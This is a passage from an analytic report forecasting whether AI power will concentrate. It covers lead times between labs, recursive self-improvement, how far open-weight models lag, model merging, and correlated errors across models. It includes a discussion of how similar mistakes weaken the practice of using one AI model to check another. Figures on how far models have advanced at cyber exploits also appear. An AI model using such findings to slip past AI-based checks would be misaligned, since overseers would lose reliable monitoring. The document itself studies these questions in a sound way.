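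Companies other than the developer can sometimes use an unreleased model. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes how another company's research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of its run. Chosen partners can have access to the best models while everyone else is at least one release behind.

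On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both groups were testing unreleased models and made their discoveries "in recent months". This timing suggests that neither company's internal models were years ahead of the other's, because a company with that lead would more likely have made such a discovery alone.

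This is suggestive but far from proof. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing, so one may have been several months ahead. It's also unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. Even if two models can both do something very hard, one may be much more capable than the other, because the discovery sets only a minimum for each company. There is also a selection effect, because there would have been no joint statement if only one company had found something. A gap of years now looks less likely, but a gap of a few months is as plausible as before.

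### AI that speeds up AI research

Unreleased models matter most if their owners can use them to build the next ones faster. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

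Doubling the completion rate doesn't double the speed of research. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it instantly, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

If tasks of this kind made up all of OpenAI's research, the speed-up would have risen from 1.30 in March to 1.85 in October. If they made up only a third, it would have risen from 1.08 to 1.18. Both estimates are generous, because they leave out the time people spend checking the agents' work and the time everyone spends waiting for experiments to run.

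This arithmetic makes it less surprising that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, October 2026). The article also reports that people still steered or contributed to about 88 percent of code changes, and that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

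About a month later, one of the lab's leaders gave a different account. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts could be true if each advance is harder to find than the last, because AI may then have to contribute more and more just to keep progress steady. Alternatively, the lab's work may have sped up in the autumn. A measured index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, so a forecaster should wait until the index starts rising faster before counting Google DeepMind as accelerating.

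### When a small lead runs away

Whether such help would turn a small lead into a large one depends on how strongly capability feeds its own growth. The simplest equation for this is

dC/dt = aC^r

C is now capability on some scale where doubling is meaningful, such as METR's time horizon. The constant a stands for everything else that drives progress, including chips and talented people. The exponent r measures the feedback. Dividing both sides by C gives the proportional growth rate, aC^(r−1), which rises with C only if r is above 1.

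Take a follower with C = 1 and a leader with C = 1.1, both with a = 1 per year. The leader's advantage over time is:

| Feedback | Start | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 10% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| r = 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| r = 1.5 | 10% | 22% | 51% | 250% |

The lead shrinks with weak feedback, persists with r = 1, and grows faster and faster with strong feedback. In the last row, the formula gives the leader infinite capability after 1.91 years and the follower after 2.00 years. In practice, shortages of chips, power or time for experiments would lower r well before then.

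In all three rows, the follower moves along the same path as the leader about five weeks later. That lag stays constant, but how much can happen in five weeks changes. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the importance of a lag depends on how long attacks and defences take. A five-week lag could therefore be harmless at first and fatal later, if the leader's growing capability cut its attack time from two years to a few days. Anyone who expects a runaway leader should watch the gap in capability as well as the lag.

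Runaway growth also doesn't guarantee that today's leader wins, because strong feedback magnifies small advantages of every kind, not only a small lead. With r = 1.5, a follower overcomes a 10 percent lead if its value of a is more than about 5 percent higher than the leader's. Compute differs between developers by much more than that. If a rose in proportion to compute, OpenAI's compute advantage at the end of 2025 would have outweighed a 10 percent lead by Anthropic many times over.

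The value of r is hard to estimate because it depends on the scale. If 5 ECI points always meant a doubling of the time horizon, a straight line on the ECI would mean exponential growth in the time horizon, with r = 1, and an upward curve would mean r above 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the index, proposes using it to detect such acceleration.

There is some sign that progress is speeding up. METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, and Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to research could speed up progress, but they call Fable's score "just one data point".

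In November 2026 the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist suggested a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that large-scale training of models to reason sped up progress at OpenAI first and at Anthropic later. The top ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, but this was mostly a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up about twofold only in late 2025. Each company's scores rose at a roughly steady rate before and after its speed-up. Each seems to have doubled its pace once, whereas if AI agents were driving ever faster progress, one might expect the frontier to have sped up twice and to be moving at four times its original pace.

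In the equation, that would be a one-off rise in a, with r still near 1. It would also be an example of a follower adopting what had put the leader ahead. Dprkay leans towards a mixture, in which Anthropic's larger Mythos models caused a sudden jump and the company's internal use of them then raised the slope to about 1.6 times its previous value. The data so far are too few and too noisy to tell these accounts apart. The next few releases could do so, because the trend should continue in a straight line if the cause was a one-off, but bend again if feedback is strong.

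### Which pattern would indicate a decisive lead

A decisive lead should appear over three or four generations of models. One record score isn't enough evidence, as the week after Fable 5.2's release showed. With each generation, the closest rival would take longer to match the leader, for instance one month, then three, then seven. The leader's ECI line would bend upwards again while its rivals' lines stayed straight. The leader would also still rank first in AI research and cybersecurity after its rivals had responded with new models.

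The lengthening lag is the easiest of these signs to observe, but also the easiest to misread, because one bad training run can produce it, and so can a gap between releases, as with Google in September. It is stronger evidence when every rival falls behind at once, since they are unlikely to all have setbacks in the same year. If the leader also starts to withhold models, the lag between released models will understate the true lag. Outside evaluators could correct for this by recording when each company's internal models first reach a given score and publishing only the dates.

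In the opposite pattern, rivals keep catching up within weeks and speed-ups spread from one company to the next. The record up to November 2026 looks more like this.

The sample forecast of a single dominant controller requires every rival's best model to be at least a year behind by the end of 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in November 2026, so the second-placed developer's lag would have to grow by about four months a year. If the lag is still only weeks at the end of 2027, it would have to grow by about six months a year after that.

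## Track how fast open-weight models spread

Anthropic and OpenAI were level again within weeks in November 2026, but few companies can compete with them. If the leading companies merged, or one government took control of them all, a single controller would have every frontier model. Open-weight models limit what that controller could keep to itself, because anyone can download and run them. If they trail the best closed models, whose weights stay private, by four months, the leading companies have a newly released capability to themselves for only about that long. A project that needed two years to turn its lead into control over everyone else would then face opponents whose AI was only four months behind its own released models.

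Publishing weights also creates risks, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer can't withdraw weights once people have copied them, and users can remove the safeguards. So the lag between open-weight models and the frontier is also the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can run a model with today's best hacking skills.

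### Estimates from three months to ten

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by about three months on average since 2023, or 7 points on the ECI. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. The increase isn't good evidence of a growing lag, because the first estimate had a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch AI changed its method between the two. It originally measured the time between the open and closed curves at each score. It now takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the last date on which the closed leader was no better.

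The lag is longer for some skills. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The score combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can build exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photos of IKEA furniture during assembly.

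The hacking lag could grow. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend. Followers who keep improving at the old pace would take about seven months longer to match it.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks gave even longer lags, measured from when a closed model first reaches a given score to when an open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same scores 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions.

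One explanation is that makers of open-weight models train on public questions more than other developers do, deliberately or by accident. Another is that the private tests are unfair to these models. Testers don't want to send secret questions to a developer's servers, so they often rent the model from another host, where a faulty setup can lower its score.

Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and reproduced some of the developer's results, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a public set of difficult science questions, compared with 90.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, compared with 60.7 percent for Opus 4.8. The two tests measure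 different skills, and the science test is nearly too easy to separate good models. Still, a forecaster should give unpublished tests more weight, because most problems in real competition are unpublished too.

### Why 8 points can mean four months or seven

The ECI gap of 8 points seems to conflict with the lag of four months. If the best score rises steadily,

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

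At 15 points a year, a rise of 8 points takes 6.4 months. The current rate depends on the period measured. Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026, and found a rise of 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points take 6.9 months. The pace between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 was faster, about 19 points a year, which reduces the time to five months.

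Most of the discrepancy between the formula and Epoch AI's estimate comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it is not significantly worse than the older leader, given the noise in the scores. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the average lag rises from four months to six, which is close to the formula's 6.4. A smaller part of the discrepancy arises because the formula uses a trend line, while Epoch AI uses the dates when models reached each score.

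For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Closed models had first passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5, so the strict lag was five months. If we instead treat a shortfall of up to 3 points as noise, Kimi K2.6 counts as level with every leading model before GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out on 5 February 2026, and the lag is under two and a half months.

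Either rule is reasonable, but a forecaster has to use the same one every time. Switching from the lenient rule this year to the strict one next year would make the lag appear to grow by half even if nothing had changed.

### One model, two months or eight months behind

The choice of test matters at least as much. yaroslavvb (2026) asked the same question in *How far behind is open-source AI?* using Artificial Analysis' general index and found much shorter lags. The table compares that result with others for the same two models. The ECI row uses the strict rule and the September scores.

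| Measure | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months | 5 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | almost 7 months | over 7 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | about 6 months | about 8 months |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | 6.9 months | 8.5 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the shortest lag on record by the first measure and one of the longer ones by the last. A fixed set of benchmarks can mislead in this way because every benchmark belongs to the period when it was designed, as *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues. The simulated attacks are closer to what a hostile project would do, since a model must plan and carry out dozens of steps in a row, but AISI regards them as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

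Extrapolating the lag is even riskier. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis' index, and the line reached zero on 3 December. On that day, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Dborin hadn't trusted the line. Averaged over 18 separate benchmarks, the lag had stayed flat at just under five months.

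Readers could make the same mistake with the figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones on METR's time horizon, a measure of task length. Mozilla estimates that the horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. If both rates lasted, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. The closed models' doubling time is more useful for converting today's lag into a difference in task length. Closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If closed models began to improve twice as fast, the same 4.4-month lag would mean they could handle tasks three times as long.

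### The gap between the United States and China

The best open-weight models now come from China, so their lag behind closed models is almost the same as China's lag behind the United States. But until September 2024, an American open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, was level with the best closed model on the ECI. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, leaving out all non-Chinese open-weight models hardly changes the results after July 2024.

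CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Two months later, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see).

Other tests from the same summer don't support that headline. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviewed 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. On the ECI, Kimi K3 scored 157 to Fable 5's 162, and closed models had passed its score 4.4 months earlier. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models.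 Kimi K3 halved the ECI gap left by GLM-5.2, a large step for one release, but the United States still led.

Chinese models lag by only several months, even though China's companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and its leading chip designer is about four years behind Nvidia. This suggests that catching up to a leading model takes much less computation than developing one. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 2 points lower.

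Followers may save some of that compute through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder, a news site, suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at building exploits. That would make sense if American developers block most requests for exploits, because there would be few answers to copy.

The open-weight lag could also grow without any change in the gap between China and the United States. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen3-Max only as an online service. If every Chinese developer did the same with its best models, everyone who relies on downloads would fall behind.

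### Downloading, running and building

Anyone with enough storage can download Kimi K3, but running it also takes many chips. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is 2,800 gigabytes, so just holding the model in memory takes 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A university or a medium-sized company could rent that many.

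Using a hosted copy is cheaper still. At the developers' list prices, one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Open weights give companies equally good AI, but running many copies takes many chips. A company with 35 chips can run one copy of Kimi K3, while a company with 350,000 could run ten thousand at once. If military strength or the pace of research depends on the number of copies, a short lag in open-weight models does little to offset concentrated compute.

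Building the next model is even harder. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. People who download such a model can adapt it but can't repeat the process that produced it. Money seems to be less of an obstacle than experience. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* credits Z.ai's results mainly to skill, and notes that the company's researchers have worked on the GLM models since 2021, longer than almost anyone else in the industry.

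Only a few developers can build open-weight models near the frontier. If they all stopped publishing, millions of people would still have their last releases, but those models would fall further behind the frontier every month. Forecasters who expect stable multipolarity because weights are spreading should therefore count these developers, since the number of downloads is a poor guide to how long open models will stay close to the frontier.

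### Adoption and restrictions

Businesses already rely on these models. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding that made Anthropic rich. They report that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. The dates differ by almost five months, and the OpenAI figure leaves out ChatGPT, so the comparison shows only that use of open-weight models is no longer marginal.

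In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

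Adoption of open-weight models disperses control over AI, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't change the model or switch it off. But many products may then share one base model, which points towards convergence. Adoption could grow if investors lose patience with expensive frontier models. Chatham House expects that attention could then shift to cheaper, good-enough open models, and that smaller countries would gain market share.

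The House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models. Amazon released one, Ergo, on 1 December. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much (*Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, The Rundown AI, December 2026). The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, The Next Web, October 2026).

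Raschka put Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These figures give a rough idea of how far open-weight models would lag if China stopped publishing weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, so the lag would start at about three months and grow daily until another country's model passed Kimi. If American developers kept their present distance from the frontier, the lag would settle at around six months, half the one-year lag in the sample forecast of a single dominant controller.

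In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would restrict the deployment of some models abroad but not access to them through websites and apps (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, AsiaOne, October 2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, so existing open weights would remain available. It also offers simpler licences for open-source exports, and the effect on new models would depend on how quickly officials grant them.

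The US government has done less to restrict publication. Mozilla reports that officials debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a new White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models doesn't cover open ones so far. Developers may also delay releases voluntarily. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A two-week delay is small compared with a lag of several months, but a customary six-month delay would matter.

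### When the leaders don't release their best models

These estimates all compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI acknowledges that they may understate the true lag, because the leading companies don't always release their most capable models. If the leader kept each model private for nine months and open-weight developers published within two weeks of finishing, a public lag of four months would mean a true lag of just over a year, which is longer than the threshold in the sample forecast.

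The objection is sound, and withholding models could also lengthen the public lag if followers depend on distillation, because they can't learn from a model whose answers they never see. But a company that keeps its best model private gives up the revenue from it, and a closed rival may release something just as good. Both discourage a nine-month delay while several companies are close to the front.

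Outsiders can sometimes measure the hidden part of the lag. Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models found weaknesses in internet cryptography, which offer a good test because the companies have kept the methods secret and no other developer can train on the answers. If an open-weight model finds the same weaknesses by the summer of 2027, even the leaders' private capabilities are spreading within about a year. If none has found them by the end of 2028, the public estimates are probably missing a large part of the lead.

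## Check whether separate models are becoming the same

Open weights let many developers build AI products, but those products may all be variations on a few models. If separate AI systems are becoming near copies of one another, that could be an early stage of convergence on one agent. Models can become alike because someone combines their parameters, because they derive from the same earlier model, or because separate training leads to the same behaviour.

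### Merging two models into one

Model merging combines the parameters of two or more trained models into a single model. The simplest method is to average them. For n models with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on,

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Another method starts from a shared base model, θ₀, and adds the changes that each version acquired in fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job:

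θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Each λᵢ sets how much of that version's change to keep. Suppose one parameter is 1.0 in the base, 1.4 in a version for coding and 0.9 in a version for medicine. With both λs at 1, the merged value is 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.3. With both at ½, it is 1.15, the average of the two versions. A real merge does this for billions of parameters. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that a merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, and that developers often average several fine-tuned versions of a model to get their best-performing one.

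Both methods usually fail unless the models descend from the same base model. The units in a layer of a neural network can be rearranged without changing what the network does, and a layer of just ten units has 3.6 million possible arrangements. Two separately trained models may therefore store the same knowledge in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuned versions of one base model keep its arrangement, and their parameters stay close together, which limits how much averaging can worsen their predictions. Song and Zheng show that, under standard assumptions, the averaged model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts) exceeds the originals' average loss by at most an amount proportional to the square of the distance between them, so halving the distance cuts this limit to a quarter.

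Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, got around part of this problem by rearranging and rotating the internal units of two independently trained models until they lined up, without changing what either model does. For two billion-parameter Pythia models, plain mixing raised the loss by up to 4.60, and their method cut this to 0.23. Loss is normally a natural logarithm, so an increase of 4.60 is like choosing the next token from 100 times as many equally likely candidates, and an increase of 0.23 is like choosing from about a quarter more.

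The damage stayed low for 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models but was much greater for OLMo-7B, which is about the same size. The method also needs compatible architectures and vocabularies. Even when it works, the mixture predicts slightly worse than its parents, so it doesn't yet combine their skills. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that most other methods assume a shared base or at least a compatible structure. Averaging Anthropic's best model with OpenAI's would almost certainly produce nonsense.

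Even a perfect merge would not unite the people or agents behind the models. It creates a new file, which many people could run for different purposes, and leaves the originals with their owners. Averaging parameters doesn't average goals either. When fine-tuning has changed the models' parameters in opposite directions, the merged model tends to get worse at all the tasks. This is quite different from two agents agreeing to pursue a combined goal. Control can also merge while the models stay separate. For example, SpaceX bought xAI without having to change any of Grok's parameters.

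### Tracing a common ancestor

Products can also become similar more directly, when many companies fine-tune the same base model. Suppose 100 companies sell 100 products, and 50 of those products use one base model, 30 use a second, 10 use a third, and 10 use a fourth. Counting by base model gives an HHI of 3,600 and an effective number of only 2.8.

A model can also inherit behaviour from another through distillation, which means training on the other model's answers. Distillation works across different architectures, so the two models' parameters may look nothing alike.

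Anyone can check the ancestry of open-weight models by comparing parameters, since fine-tuned versions stay close to their base. For closed models, shared mistakes are a better clue to common ancestry than shared knowledge, because unrelated models should all know the capital of France but have less reason to give the same wrong answers to thousands of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 percent of a 14,042-question test and chose the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Two Llama models known to be related matched on 97 percent.

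Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models. The match strongly suggests a connection, but it doesn't show whether that connection is distillation, a shared base model or a licensing deal. Weaker matches are even harder to interpret, because developers train on much of the same public text, including text that other companies' models wrote.

### What shared errors measure

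Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If both are in fact wrong on 12 percent, their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

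Here that is 0.12 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so ρ is 0.5.

The difference matters if AI systems are to check one another, as Evans and colleagues propose for a plural order. If the models' errors were independent, the second model would be right on 80 percent of the questions the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, it is right on only 40 percent, because the two models share 12 of every 20 errors.

Kim and colleagues measured such overlaps in two large collections of multiple-choice results. The first, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, covered 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. The second, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options. The rate there was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

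They then estimated what makes two models' errors match. On HELM, a shared developer added 2.2 percentage points to the rate of matching errors. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by 13.5 points. On Hugging Face, a shared developer (6.6 points) or a shared architecture (7.6) raised the rate more than the same increase in accuracy (5.0).

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Their measure builds on a simple adjustment for accuracy:

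likeness = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. In the example, independent models would agree on 64 + 4 = 68 percent of questions. The actual models agree on 72 + 12 = 84 percent, so their likeness is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

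Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, to exclude pairs of related models. Similarity rose strongly with capability. But a developer can distil a rival's model, so some related pairs may remain. Both studies also compare strong models with weak ones rather than models from different years. To show that models are *becoming* more alike, someone would have to ask each year's models the same questions and compare pairs of equal accuracy.

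AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of a Llama model's. But the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

If shared ancestry caused most of the similarity, the errors of models from different developers should be much more independent. Several studies from 2026 suggest they aren't. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on a mixture of exam questions. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether 15 open-weight models could tell true claims from false ones, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity as well as their text. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI judges that choose the better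 of two answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models, including GPT-4o, which is now old, forecast 568 events.

| Task | Error correlation between developers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Chen) | 0.46 | 0.53 within a family |
| True or false claims, internal activity (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.36 within a family |
| Judging answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.42 | 0.40 among Gemini models |
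| Forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 0.1–0.3 among people |

The rows use different tasks and methods, so 0.77 doesn't mean that forecasters are three times as alike as the models in the second row. Forecasting also produces some correlation by itself, because an event that surprises everyone pushes everyone's errors in the same direction. Comparisons within each row are safer, and they show that a shared developer adds little correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear effect of model family when small models estimated unfamiliar quantities.

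Choosing a checker from another family therefore helps only modestly. In the second row, it reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. A more accurate checker would usually help more.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen gave a set of mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. The pairwise correlations predicted only about 2 percent. Voting among the models could not have produced a correct answer to any of those 17 problems. But 17 problems is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would make every model appear to fail.

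Answer keys won't exist for questions that no person can answer. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues ask models about a claim and its opposite separately. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, we can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is true. The method misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it will find fewer shared errors as models stop contradicting themselves.

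### Whether hard questions explain the likeness

Two models' errors can be correlated even if the models aren't similar. Suppose a third of the questions are hard, and each model gets 60 percent of those wrong and all the easy ones right. Each is then wrong on 20 percent of all questions. If their errors on the hard questions are independent, both are wrong on ⅓ × 0.6 × 0.6, or 12 percent, of all questions. That figure and the correlation of 0.5 are the same as before, but here the correlation comes entirely from some questions being harder than others.

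Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) made this objection precise in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalysed the two collections from Kim and colleagues' study, which Garg had also worked on, and allowed for how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

Their second experiment shows why this isn't conclusive. The researchers judged a question's difficulty only by how many models missed it. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed alike, because any question they all missed counted as hard. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. If every model had the same blind spot, this method would classify the blind spot as a hard question. Among models on Hugging Face, some similarity remained after adjusting for difficulty, and the models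 still clustered by family, contributor or development process.

The cause of shared errors matters a great deal for a forecast of convergence, because two models can miss the same questions when the questions are hard, even if the models aren't becoming the same. The cause hardly matters to someone who relies on one model to check another, since both are wrong on 12 percent either way.

### Similar answers to open questions

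Questions without a right answer avoid the problem of difficulty. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. For each of 100 requests, they drew 50 answers from each model and turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers called it a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver.

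*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison. Two descriptions of the same phone case will share words and format even if their ideas differ. When pairs of answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of them still passed the 0.8 mark that the original study used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

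Their own test with newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI found strong agreement on the metaphor, with the river appearing in 80.5 percent of 750 answers. Among answers that committed to one metaphor, the share was 85.1 percent, which makes the effective number of metaphors at most 1.4. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Since a user can change this habit with one sentence, it is weak evidence that the models share a fixed mind.

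The original study also had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) added them for 390 prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.657 between different people's answers, 0.750 between answers from different open-weight models, and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model, so switching models still adds some variety. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, which could inflate their similarity scores. The researchers ruled this out for repeated answers from one model but didn't report the same check for different models.

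### Whether values converge

Wrong answers and metaphors don't show what a model would try to bring about. The closest these studies come to measuring values is a test of taste. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of many answers and compared their ratings with those of AI models. The AI ratings matched people's less well where people disagreed with one another. The researchers suspect that models are trained as if there were a single consensus about quality. Even if all models shared that consensus, they could agree on what makes good advertising copy and still try to bring about different futures.

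A direct test would give many models the same moral and political dilemmas each year and use people's answers as the baseline. Suppose two models choose the same option in 85 percent of two-option dilemmas. Coin flips would match 50 percent of the time, but if two randomly chosen people agree 80 percent of the time, the models are barely more alike than people are. The adjustment for accuracy doesn't apply here, because a dilemma has no answer key. Measuring stated values is only a first step, since a model may act differently from how it answers a questionnaire.

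### Pressures that push models apart

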